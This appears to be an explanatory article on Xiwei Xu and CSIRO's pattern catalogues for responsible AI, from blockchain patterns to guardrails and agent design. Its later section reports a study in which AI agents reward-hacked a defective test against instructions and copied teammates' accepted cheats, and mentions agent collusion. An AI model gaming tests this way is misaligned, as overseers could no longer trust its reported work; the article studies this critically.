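# Xiwei Xu and CSIRO's pattern-based approach to responsible and safe AI engineering

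## Who is Xiwei Xu, and why treat responsible AI as a software engineering problem?

Xiwei (Sherry) Xu is a software architect at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Software architecture concerns the main parts of a software system, how they connect, and the properties that result. Since about 2021, Xu and several colleagues, chiefly Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Jon Whittle, have applied it to responsible AI, which means developing and using AI in ways that benefit people and society and keep its risks low. They collect solutions that have worked before and write them up as patterns, a format software engineers have long used and Xu had already applied to blockchain.

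Xu earned her doctorate at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and worked at National ICT Australia (NICTA), which is listed as her former affiliation in dblp's bibliographic record *Xiwei Xu 0001*. Data61 was formed when NICTA merged with CSIRO's Digital Productivity team, according to UNSW's *Dr Liming Zhu*. From 2015 Xu worked on the architecture of blockchain applications, and her main honours are for work from that period. Her CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Sherry Xu*, lists a 2026 Most Influential Paper Award from the International Conference on Software Architecture for "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", and a 2025 Test of Time Award from the business process management conference BPM. It also says she placed fourth worldwide in a ranking of software engineering researchers. Xu told Donnellan (2021) that the ranking groups scholars by seniority, placed her in the middle group,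 and counts citations per year from 2013 to 2020. It therefore does not reflect her work on AI, which she described in the same interview as a new direction at an early stage.

Xu is now a principal research scientist with adjunct posts at UNSW and the University of Tasmania. She works on AI agents and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. By August 2025, Lu led Data61's Software Systems research group, which had about 40 staff in five teams, according to *Software Systems Research Group*. An author biography from the publisher InformIT that names Xu as the group's leader is out of date. Lu is also first author of most of the group's responsible AI papers, with Xu among the co-authors.

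### What a pattern is

A pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that keeps coming up in a given context. Xu, Pautasso and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications*, set out nineteen of them. A blockchain is a shared record that many parties hold and add to, with no central authority, and whose past entries nobody can in practice alter. Programs that run on it, smart contracts, can read only what is already on the chain. A contract that pays out on a bet about the weather has no way to look up the weather. The pattern "Centralized Oracle" deals with this problem:

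| Part of the pattern | Centralized Oracle |
|---|---|
| Context | An application on a blockchain has to interact with outside systems. |
| Problem | Smart contracts cannot see the state of the outside world. |
| Solution | A trusted third party, the oracle, checks the outside fact, signs the result and adds it to the chain as a transaction. |
| Benefits | The contract can use outside data, at lower cost and with less effort than several oracles would need. |
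| Drawbacks | Everyone must trust the oracle, nobody on the chain can check its data fully, the fact may change later, and one failure can stop the process. |
| Known uses | Bitcoin oracles, the oracle service Provable, the Corda platform. |

The full entry also lists the competing forces (here, the security of a closed environment and the need for outside data) and related patterns. One related pattern, "Decentralized Oracle", uses several oracles that vote on the result. This removes the single point of failure, but retrieving data costs more as oracles are added, and participants must trust several third parties. An engineer who reads both entries can compare the drawbacks of each choice before building anything.

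A list of known uses shows that somebody has adopted a solution, but not how well it performed. In *Blockchain software patterns for the design of decentralized applications*, Six, Herbaut and Salinesi (2022) independently reviewed the literature and found 120 distinct patterns, but warned that the few existing collections had not been extensively tested in industrial applications.

### From blockchain to AI

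Blockchain architects assume that some participants are unreliable or dishonest, and they arrange the parts so that users can still depend on the whole. AI poses a similar design problem, except that the part that may be unreliable is a learned model. In *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued that it is "impossible (not simply hard)" for developers to fully specify the goals, side effects and constraints of an autonomous system. They concluded that no single safeguard can guarantee a good outcome. Each one lowers the risk somewhat, and people have to keep monitoring the system after release.

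Blockchain is only a partial parallel for AI. Much of a blockchain's reliability rests on cryptography and on rules for reaching agreement, which engineers can analyse mathematically. They have no comparable methods for most of what people want from an AI system.

Some of the earlier work did carry over to a project on predicting crop yields. The project needed farmers' data to train a model, but the farmers did not want to hand it over. The team therefore used federated learning, training models on local servers and sending only those models to a central server, which combined them. Like the Centralized Oracle, the central server was a possible single point of failure, so the team designed a decentralised aggregator to replace it. Registries recorded which farmers had contributed and which version of each local model had gone into the combined model.

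Zhu and colleagues found gaps in other parts of the project when they compared it with the government's ethics principles. Farmers could withdraw and have their data deleted, but the team did not immediately update the model trained on those data. Wellbeing remained a broad goal with no measure. A legal agreement covered accountability, but nobody had assigned it to particular roles. The comparison was retrospective, so the project illustrates the approach but does not test it.

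### Eight principles and a gap

The principles in question were the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). They are voluntary, and there are eight:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should do good for the people they touch, for society at large and for the natural world.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy.
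- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should operate reliably in accordance with their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
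- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for outcomes, with human oversight.

The launch drew immediate criticism. InnovationAus reported that Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, considered it a public relations exercise that would not change what companies did. The Data61 group accepted the principles but objected that nobody could build from them. The principle of fairness, for example, does not specify which groups to compare, when to test, or who chooses between a fairer model and a more accurate one.

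Much of the technical research focused on algorithms. Zhu and colleagues described methods that clean the training data, constrain the learning process, adjust the trained model or correct its predictions. Some of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, but they work only for properties that someone can write as a formula, mainly certain kinds of fairness and privacy. They also have little connection with how teams gather requirements, design a system or run it. For example, a lender can use a formula to compare error rates between two groups of loan applicants, but it needs some other way to give rejected applicants someone to appeal to.

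The Australian Government has since moved towards more practical instructions. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) has six practices, including deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. But the gap between principles and practice remains. The law firm Maddocks cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented responsible AI practices.

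### What developers said they did

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI: An Empirical Study and Operationalised Patterns* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), with Xu as third author, draws on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers to examine how developers handled the principles. All the interviewees worked at CSIRO, and twelve led teams or groups. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity and five in land and water. The interviews took place between February and April 2021 and had a median length of 37 minutes.

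Most of what they described was partial or manual. One project had gone through a long privacy impact assessment, but Lu and colleagues found that teams typically assessed risk once and then forgot about it, which works poorly for a model that keeps learning. Teams tended to treat wellbeing as a benefit of their project (better yield forecasts for a grass species, in one case) and not as a requirement anyone could verify. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other without asking the people affected. One team searched its footage by hand to make sure no frame contained a person. Most interviewees kept versions of their code, but tools for tracking code, data, model and settings together were lacking.

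One interviewee had deliberately accepted slightly lower performance for a model whose reasoning was easier to explain. Another thought explanations were needed only until people knew that a system worked.

Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Accountability came up in 13, wellbeing in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3. These counts don't measure compliance with the principles. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* that the interviewers gave each person a summary of the principles and began with the three or four that seemed most relevant to that person's work, so a low count may mean only that other principles came to mind first.

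Sanderson and colleagues used the same interviews as Lu and colleagues. Their paper, of which Xu is not an author, has the same number of interviews, the same months, the same mix of jobs and the same counts, and several quotations match. It arranges the material by principle, while Lu and colleagues arranged it by stage of development, so it gives more room to particular tensions. For example, finding out who was responsible for a failure may require sensitive information that the parties want to keep private. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which Xu co-authored, also uses these interviews. All three papers therefore rest on 21 interviews inside one public research agency. Lu and colleagues believed their findings would generalise to most AI teams, which seems optimistic because a start-up or a bank works under quite different pressures.

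### The 2022 roadmap

*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a broader survey with Xu again as third author, came out four months after the interview paper. It reviewed 159 studies, including only papers that offered concrete solutions and excluding those about high-level frameworks. The roadmap won an ACM Distinguished Paper Award at CAIN 2022, a conference on AI engineering, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*.

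The authors sorted the solutions into governance, development process and system design, and named ten research challenges. Four of the challenges concern governance: building rules that connect industry, organisations and teams; tying those rules to particular people and stages of work; getting software engineers and other specialists to understand each other; and educating students.

Four more challenges concern process. Teams need to combine the experimental work of training models with ordinary software development, and to turn principles into checkable requirements. They also need to keep monitoring what a system does in use, since a model can score well on accuracy while the service around it treats people badly. The fourth challenge is to design for both trustworthiness, which is a system's actual ability to meet the principles, and trust, which is a user's estimate of that ability.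 Because the estimate can be wrong, people may reject a sound system or rely too much on a poor one.

The last two challenges, which concern the system itself, are to define an architectural style for responsible AI and to manage trade-offs between principles. The catalogue of patterns proposed for managing those trade-offs became the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue.

### Responsibility as a property of the whole system

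All of this rests on the claim that responsibility belongs to the whole system and the process that produces it, as well as to the model. Lu and colleagues argued in both papers that AI and non-AI components can together produce behaviour that neither shows alone. Testing the model by itself would miss the feedback loop in which its decisions change what people and other software do, and that activity generates new data that may be used in the next round of training.

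The best support for the claim is probably an example from the interviews. A drone carries an automated system that a remote pilot can disable with a switch. One interviewee asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch and nothing changes because the radio link has failed. Improving the model would not repair the link or determine who is responsible for a crash, which depends on how an organisation has assigned its duties.

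By the same reasoning, engineers can reduce harm without changing the model. The roadmap suggests having a system make recommendations for a person to approve, releasing a new version to a few users first, and making decisions reversible. In a clinical project from the interviews, clinicians could send patients for further review even when the system had not flagged them as high risk, which keeps some of the model's mistakes from affecting patients.

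For accountability and contestability, the claim is close to true by definition, because people cannot appeal a decision to a set of model weights. For fairness or reliability, how much the surrounding system can make up for a weak model is an empirical question, and the interviews provide little evidence on it. Most interviewees worked mainly on models, and Lu and colleagues reported only that some of them recognised the importance of the wider system. Safeguards outside the model also have limits. One pattern in the roadmap, the "continuous validator", monitors a running system against ethical measures set in advance. Its listed drawback is that it is difficult to use for risks that are hard to quantify, which is much the same weakness the group had found in the algorithms.

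## What do the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue and the book tell people to do?

The catalogue that the roadmap proposed has advice for regulators and company boards as well as programmers. CSIRO compares it to a deck of instructional cards. The academic version appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, and a free version is online. A book followed in December 2023.

### How the group built the catalogue

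Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drew the patterns in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* from 205 academic works and 69 items of grey literature, which is material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside academic journals. They searched up to 31 July 2022 with combinations of terms for AI, responsibility and solutions, taking most of the responsibility terms from Australia's eight principles. They searched five databases for academic work and the first ten pages of Google results for grey literature. They also followed up references, starting from the most cited papers on responsible AI and on each principle.

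They left out anything that discussed only principles or only algorithms. They grouped the grey literature by company, so thirteen tools on Microsoft's website counted as one item.

When a solution recurred, the group wrote it up as a pattern. For example, several papers used federated learning to protect privacy, so the group wrote the pattern "federated learner". The group found some of the known uses by searching further by hand, and a few come from outside AI. One example for independent oversight is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents.

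The paper describes 55 patterns in three groups:

| Group | Level, stage or layer | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Industry | 8 | Regulatory sandbox, certification, trust mark |
| | Organisation | 8 | Ethics committee, role-level accountability contract, software bill of materials |
| | Team | 8 | Diverse team, failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis |
| Process | Requirements | 4 | AI suitability assessment, verifiable ethical requirement |
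| | Design | 5 | System-level simulation |
| | Implementation | 3 | Governance via APIs |
| | Testing | 2 | Ethical acceptance testing |
| | Operation | 3 | Continuous deployment, repeated risk assessment |
| Product | Supply chain | 4 | Co-versioning registry, federated learner |
| | System | 3 | AI mode switcher, multi-model decision-maker |
| | Operation infrastructure | 7 | Continuous ethical validator, ethical black box |

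*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) counted 63 patterns because it included more product patterns for fairness, privacy and explainability. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, has replaced "ethical" with "RAI" in many pattern names and maps the patterns to the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

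The split between product and process goes back to the 2021 chapter "AI and Ethics", in which Zhu and colleagues advised teams to rely more on process where a principle is hard to define or quantify.

### Governance patterns

The industry-level patterns are mainly for regulators and standards bodies. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new AI product in the real market under relaxed rules, for a limited time, on a small scale and with safeguards. Applying may cost the company extra money, and a product that does well in the trial may do badly on a large scale or in another setting. A trust mark is a seal of endorsement that buyers can recognise without technical knowledge. It matters most to small, little-known companies, but consumers may not believe that a system with the mark behaves better than one without it.

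A role-level accountability contract sets out what each role inside an organisation is responsible for and who is accountable if the system goes wrong. The crop-yield project had no such contract. Lu and colleagues expect these contracts to keep developers thinking about ethics at every step, but admit they may cause stress for employees at all levels. A contract could also leave a junior employee answerable for a more senior colleague's decision, unless each role has authority to match its duties.

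A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. Each entry gives at least the component's name, version and supplier, what it depends on, who wrote the entry and when. If someone discovers a security flaw in a vision model bought from a supplier, a company with this list can look up which of its products contain that model. The list needs frequent updates because AI systems change often. The catalogue has a matching product pattern for a registry, which stores the list in machine-readable form and can also hold documents about the models and their training data.

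Two of the team-level patterns are decades-old methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, experts go through a design part by part, identify how each part might fail, and rank the risks. This method tends to miss complex system-wide failures. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories introduced in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, starts with an accident and works back through the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. Fault trees become unwieldy for large systems and can hardly represent time.

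### Process patterns

The first step in the process patterns is to decide whether a system needs AI at all. Simple hand-written rules are often cheaper and more predictable than AI, and sometimes work better.

If the team goes ahead, it should make every ethical requirement verifiable, with criteria that a person or a machine can check later. In the chatbot paper, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a testable requirement that every response come with several language options, including an Indigenous one.

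The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue advises teams to revise or remove requirements that nobody can check. This is risky because human-centred values are among the hardest principles to quantify, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A team under time pressure could follow the advice and delete the requirements that matter most to the people affected.

Later patterns limit the damage from problems the team has missed. Under "RAI governance via APIs", a developer keeps a powerful model on its own servers and lets customers send requests to it, so the developer can restrict harmful uses. The example given was OpenAI's GPT-3. Operators can also release a new version to a few users first, as the roadmap suggested, and keep the old one running so they can quickly move people back if something goes wrong. However, running several versions at once is complex and expensive.

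### Product patterns

Product patterns are parts that engineers build into the system or its surroundings. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a paper in *IEEE Software*, had already described the same fourteen patterns and linked each to the point in a running system's life when it takes effect.

Several of the patterns adapt older reliability methods. A multi-model decision-maker gives the same task to different models and accepts, for example, the majority answer or only a unanimous one. Homogeneous redundancy uses several identical components, such as two brake controllers, and compares their outputs. This raises running costs and can slow the system down. It also offers little protection against a badly trained model, because two identical copies will usually make the same mistake.

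An ethical sandbox isolates an AI component from the rest of the system while it runs. The developers set an "ethical margin", the highest probability they will accept of the component breaking a requirement, and a watchdog can limit how long it runs. For example, Lu and colleagues suggest switching on an untested vision system for only five minutes on bridges built for autonomous vehicles.

### A self-driving car makes a wrong decision

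Lu and colleagues use cars to illustrate many of the product patterns, though they do not follow a single incident from start to finish. Suppose a car's vision model fails to recognise a temporary barrier, and the navigation system plans a path through a closed lane.

The continuous ethical validator, carried over from the roadmap, might require a minimum distance from any obstacle. If the planned path breaks that rule, the validator sends an alert, but it doesn't steer or brake. It may also miss the problem if it relies on the same vision model that failed to detect the barrier. Another pattern, the global-view auditor, compares what several vehicles have perceived, so it could reveal the discrepancy if a second car had detected the barrier.

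The AI mode switcher is the part that can prevent a crash, because it lets the driver reject the suggested path or turn off automated driving. It can include a built-in guard that allows the AI to run only in conditions the developers have approved, which might have kept the system from driving through roadworks. It can also include a fallback that returns the system to its state before the decision, although this can't undo a collision. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* lists known uses including Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that a staff member can switch to manual driving by braking. The same entry warns that repeatedly switching the AI on and off may hurt performance in systems that run in near real time. A car is such a system, and its driver may also have only a second or two to notice the alert and act.

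If the driver brakes in time, the ethical black box keeps a record of the near miss. It continuously records sensor data, the system's internal state and decisions, the actions of both system and driver, and their effects, with times and locations. An investigator could use it to establish that the vision model had classified the road as clear and that the driver, not the software, had stopped the car. The main drawback Lu and colleagues list is privacy, since the same data show where people went and how they drove. The designers also have to decide what to record and where to keep it.

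The developers can't tell from the black box why the model missed the barrier. To find out, they need the co-versioning registry, which links each version of the model to the data, code and settings that produced it. They might find that the training images included hardly any temporary barriers. They could then add more, retrain the model, register the new version and release it to a few cars first. Keeping these records adds complexity and cost.

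CSIRO's *System-level Product Design Patterns* sets out a similar cycle, in which a near miss leads to an update and may lead to an audit. If the system no longer meets its requirements, the people responsible can decide to abandon it.

### Federated learning with a registry

One of the group's earlier projects had already combined a federated learner with a co-versioning registry, and it came with experiments. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, with Xu as a co-author, designed a system for hospitals that want to train a shared model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays without exchanging the images. It works in four steps:

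1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays. Its software then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sends it in encrypted form to a smart contract on a blockchain, together with a hash identifying the version of the data.
3. The server averages the hospitals' models into a global model and records a hash of that too.
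4. The hospitals receive the global model, and the cycle repeats.

The models stay in ordinary databases because they are too large for the blockchain. An auditor can hash a stored model and compare the result with the entry on the chain, which also identifies the hospital that sent the model. If the global model performs badly, the auditor can trace each contribution.

The registry cannot show that the X-rays were genuine, although this was one of the problems Lo and colleagues set out to solve. The data version consists only of a timestamp and the size of the dataset, so a hospital could train on different data of the same size and the record would look the same.

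In tests with three clients, recording one model took 2.3 seconds on average. When all three uploaded one after another, the average rose to 5.9 seconds and the longest delay was about 16 seconds. Reading a record took about 4 milliseconds. These delays are probably small enough for most training.

The second part of the design deals with fairness. Normal X-rays far outnumber those showing disease, so a model can score well by favouring "normal". Lo and colleagues weight each image by the total number of images in the test set divided by the number in that image's class. Of the 5,305 images in the test set, 2,541 were normal and 324 showed pneumonia, so a normal X-ray has a weight of about 2.1 and a pneumonia X-ray about 16.4. A given pneumonia image is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be drawn for training as a given normal one.

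They tried this on 21,220 public X-rays with two kinds of neural network, ResNet50 and GhostNet, in three groups of experiments. The test accuracies were:

| Group | Network | Ordinary sampling | Weighted sampling | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | 82.34% | 82.53% | +0.19 |
| 1 | GhostNet | 82.39% | 82.92% | +0.53 |
| 2 | ResNet50 | 81.55% | 79.26% | −2.29 |
| 2 | GhostNet | 81.49% | 84.90% | +3.41 |
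| 3 | ResNet50 | 64.28% | 75.76% | +11.48 |
| 3 | GhostNet | 85.22% | 85.30% | +0.08 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, but three of those gains were at most slightly more than half a point. The gain in group 3 was large mostly because the result without weighting was unusually poor. ResNet50's accuracy with ordinary sampling varied by 18 points between groups, so six comparisons are too few to establish how much the method helps.

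Lo and colleagues also compared the best model trained with ordinary sampling and the best trained with weighted sampling on a balanced set of 900 images per class. The first leaned towards "normal", while the second identified more COVID-19 cases. This is better evidence for the method, but the balanced set may have included images that were available for training. The collection had only 1,347 pneumonia images, and 324 of them were in the original test set. If the balanced set came from the same collection, at least 576 of its pneumonia images had been available for training.

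The experiment also left out the differences in patient mix between hospitals that had motivated the design. The team shuffled the images and divided them evenly, so all three clients had almost the same mix. "Fairness" here means balance between diagnoses. The experiment did not examine whether the model works equally well for women and men, or for patients of different ages.

### A chatbot for a bank

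The chatbot study applied the full catalogue to one kind of product. Its authors came from CSIRO, the Australian bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. They went through the development of a financial-services chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform, identified risks at each stage and recommended patterns. Risk assessment applies throughout, and these are the main additions:

| Stage | Risks | Recommended patterns |
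|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unethical purpose, offensive name or tone | Ethical user story, verifiable requirement |
| Conversation design | Biased or sensitive training data, experts with similar backgrounds | Data requirements for the whole lifecycle, diverse team, ethics training, explainable interface |
| Implementation | Wrong settings, insecure data storage | AI mode switcher, co-versioning registry, reuse of approved components |
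| Testing | Ethical problems in the test cases | Assessment of test cases, acceptance testing |
| Deployment | Harm on a large scale | Phased release, standardised reporting |
| Monitoring | Wrong measures, unethical answers, biased feedback | Black box, independent oversight |

Some patterns take a different form here than in a car. The mode switcher becomes a rule that developers must approve any settings the machine-learning software suggests. The black box becomes a store of chat histories for experts or auditors to review. Lu and colleagues warn that reviewers may judge the same conversation differently.

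The study also added two patterns to the catalogue, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, a standard machine learning technique, developers divide the data into several parts and test on each part in turn, after training a model on the rest.

Lu and colleagues concluded that they had demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness, but they measured no outcomes. They did not compare a chatbot built with the patterns to one built without them, or report any change in errors or complaints. They showed only that someone who knows the catalogue can find a relevant pattern for each risk they identified. The chatbot was also a fairly easy case, because experts wrote its answers in advance and the software mainly had to match each question to the right one, whereas ChatGPT composes its own answers.

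### What the book adds

*Responsible AI* (2023), a book by Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu, gives each of the three groups of patterns its own chapter. It adds a reference architecture, a template showing how the product patterns fit together in one system, and a chapter on techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability. They wrote most of the book between mid-2022 and mid-2023, according to its closing chapter, *The Future of Responsible AI*, so ChatGPT came out while they were working on it.

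The book is also easier for a newcomer to follow. Its second chapter, CSIRO's *Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2023), imagines how a company might build Robbie, the robot nanny in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, today. Asimov's three laws require robots to protect humans, obey them and protect themselves, in that order. The laws partly cover four of Australia's eight principles (wellbeing, reliability, transparency and contestability) and miss the other four. Transparency is only partly covered, for example, because Robbie has to explain himself if someone orders him to, but doesn't have to volunteer that he has been cheating at hide-and-seek.

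The imaginary company's board then works through the governance patterns. It orders a risk assessment, makes ethics training compulsory for everyone on the project, and requires checks on all bought-in components. It also sets up an ethics committee, finds that none of its members knows enough about ethics, and halts the project until it has recruited someone who does. When the chief executive asks whether these measures are enough, the chair cannot think of any others, so the chair commissions an independent review and puts the project on the board's agenda every quarter.

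The case studies at the end move from fiction to real companies. One covers how the telecommunications company Telstra sets its AI policy, assesses risks and learns from practice. Another describes the independent audit of Reejig's AI for recruiting and managing staff, and the framework behind it. The third chapter in this part, on diversity and inclusion in AI, consists mostly of definitions and guidelines.

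## How does the approach deal with foundation models, agents and alignment?

In its first catalogue, the group mostly assumed that a team could inspect and retrain its own model, as in the example of the missed barrier. A company that builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model, often cannot, because another company trained the model, may keep the training data private, and may replace the model with a new version.

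*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, with Xu as third author) compares three ways to obtain a foundation model. A company can use an external model, which can be cheap and may handle a wider range of tasks. It can also fine-tune an external model, adjusting it with data from the company's own field. Training a model in-house is very expensive but gives the company control over the whole process.

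A company that uses an external model controls only what surrounds it: the instructions and documents that go in, the outputs that come out, and the tools the model can use. The company therefore almost has to work at the level of the system.

Agents use foundation models to plan steps and act through tools in pursuit of a goal the user supplies. They add another difficulty because responsibility for an agent's actions may be spread over its owner, the model's provider, and whoever supplies the tools and other agents it calls on.

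### A template for agents

Lu and colleagues answered with a reference architecture, or template, for agents. They based it on a review of 57 studies and on their own work on two systems, one of them an agent for scientific discovery. A request passes through it roughly like this:

1. The agent gathers context and works out the goal, which the user confirms. A template then turns the goal into a prompt with constraints on content and format.
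2. It draws on its memory. Short-term memory is whatever fits into the text the model can read at once. Everything else sits in long-term storage, and the agent has to retrieve it before the model can use it.
3. It breaks the goal into tasks and may revise the plan after feedback from itself, another agent or a person.
4. A task executor carries out the plan. It can search a registry for suitable tools and agents, or even generate new ones.
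5. A task monitor tracks progress and manages the queue of remaining tasks.

Several patterns from the first catalogue reappear as plug-ins around this process. The black box now records what goes into and out of every component, including the safeguards. A continuous risk assessor watches for misuse. The agent can use a bill of materials for external models and tools to refuse to run any of doubtful origin.

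The main new safeguard is the guardrail, a component that checks the inputs and outputs of a model or agent and can block or change them. Input guardrails might remove a customer's name from a prompt. Others check retrieved documents, the model's output, or the intermediate steps of a plan. Execution guardrails can hold lists of permitted and forbidden actions. An explainer component describes the agent's reasoning to the user, though Lu and colleagues concede that these explanations are hard to verify.

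To evaluate the template, they mapped it onto two existing systems. MetaGPT has several agents play the roles in a software company, and HuggingGPT uses a language model to choose other AI models for a task. Most of the parts matched. This is a reasonable check that the template leaves out nothing obvious, but it doesn't show whether agents built from the template behave better.

### One task through the agent patterns

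*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which Xu also co-authored, uses the same 57 studies to describe 18 patterns in the format of the earlier catalogues. It adds a decision model, a chart that links each design question to alternative patterns and shows their strengths in green and drawbacks in orange. Architects can take the questions in any order.

As an illustration, suppose a university employee asks an agent to organise a two-day workshop for 40 people on a fixed budget.

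A passive goal creator works from the typed request and from memory, such as the records of last year's workshop. It is quick and simple, but it can miss needs the employee forgets to mention, such as wheelchair access for some guests. A proactive goal creator also captures the user's surroundings, for example through screenshots or a camera, which helps people who cannot easily type. Liu and colleagues advise notifying users about the capture, but they list overhead as the only drawback, which is odd because screenshots and cameras can also invade privacy.

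The agent can ask the model for the whole plan in one query, which saves money but may oversimplify the task. Or it can query the model at every step, which costs more but lets the employee correct the plan along the way. A single-path plan goes from venue to caterer to invitations without branching. A multi-path plan offers several venues, and the choice of venue determines which caterers come up next. This suits people with definite preferences but takes more back-and-forth. Newer models do much of their step-by-step reasoning within a single query, so the choice between one query and many probably matters less than it did in 2024.

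**Reflection.** The agent can review its own plan, which avoids the overhead of communicating with anyone else, but an agent that misread the budget may misread it again. Under cross-reflection, a different agent or model reviews the plan, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable if its advice causes harm. The employee can also review the plan and object before the agent spends anything, though human feedback may be vague or skewed, and each round takes time.

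**Cooperation.** Liu and colleagues describe three ways for several agents to work together:

| Pattern | How it works | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | A planner divides the work, an assigner hands it out and workers do it. | Clear responsibilities; another agent can replace one that fails. | Communication and the price of each agent's services. |
| Debate-based | Agents exchange answers and criticisms until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. | Visible arguments; agents adapt to one another. | Depends on their ability to argue and evaluate; hard to manage with many agents; some may have to withhold private data. |
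| Voting-based | A coordinating agent puts suggestions to a vote. | A record of who chose what; several agents' knowledge. | Some agents may gain most of the power; communication. |

**Tools and guardrails.** A registry helps the agent find a booking service, and an adapter converts its request into the format the service expects. Guardrails can strip the guests' medical details from a message before it reaches an external model. Building and running guardrails takes data and computing power, and complex ones produce results that are hard to explain. Each guardrail catches only what it checks for, so a privacy guardrail would let through a booking in the wrong city.

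Developers can use an agent evaluator to test all of this before release and while the agent runs, but the results are only as good as the test cases.

### When reviewers share a mistake

Voting is attractive because a group should be harder to fool than one agent. A made-up calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose three agents check whether the workshop plan is within budget, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if two of them err or all three do. If they err independently, the probability is

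3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five reviewers it would fall to about 0.9%. But if the reviewers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many there are. If they share a single judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the rate is 6.4%.

Reviewers that run on the same foundation model are unlikely to be fully independent. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted on 24 urban projects. The agents tended towards uniform choices, while human voters had diverse preferences. The experiment compared preferences rather than errors, so the result is only suggestive.

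In their introduction, Liu and colleagues name correlated failures and collusion between agents as problems in multi-agent systems. Their entry on voting describes group decisions as more accurate and reliable than a single agent's but doesn't repeat the warning, so an architect who read only that entry would not learn that the benefit depends on avoiding these problems. The reference architecture includes a partial remedy, N-version programming, which here means basing the agent's reasoning on different versions of foundation models. How much this helps depends on how differently the versions fail.

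Agents can also pick up a fault from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating on the measure instead of doing the task. Agents made about 20,000 submissions, counting agents that took part in several rounds more than once. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming exercises included a defective automated test, which the agents had instructions not to circumvent and could report.

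Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. After a planted cheat, the share of rule-breakers in networks of 256 agents grew from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, according to Newsroom America. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 worker agents broke the rules even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution.

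Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. They still raise a concern about the catalogue, because Liu and colleagues suggest that agents in a debate might benefit from imitating one another, and some of their patterns let agents share memory. Vaid's agents picked up cheating through similar contact.

Newsroom America also reports that warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread, and a system designer could build in such warnings. It adds that Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a teammate cheat successfully, so the choice of model matters too.

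### Reviewing a tax agent

After choosing patterns, an architect still has to check whether they suit the agent. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, including Xu, 2025) adapts an established method for this, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which tests a design against concrete scenarios before anyone builds it. Rick Kazman, one of the people who created the original method, also co-wrote the paper.

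Lu and colleagues argue that agents need different treatment because they make many design decisions while running. An agent may put together a new workflow for every request, so an architect cannot check each one in advance. The architect can instead set limits, such as a cap on computing costs or a fallback when something fails, which makes guardrails the main point of control.

Reviewers begin with the agent's goals, the rules that apply to it, the qualities it needs and its current design. They then write scenarios, rank them, analyse how the design would handle them and recommend changes. After release, they monitor risks and revise the scenarios as the agent changes. Lu and colleagues give reviewers eleven general scenarios, each covering one quality, such as safety, security, fairness or contestability. Each scenario specifies who or what triggers an event, the event, the conditions,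 the component affected, the right response and a way to measure that response.

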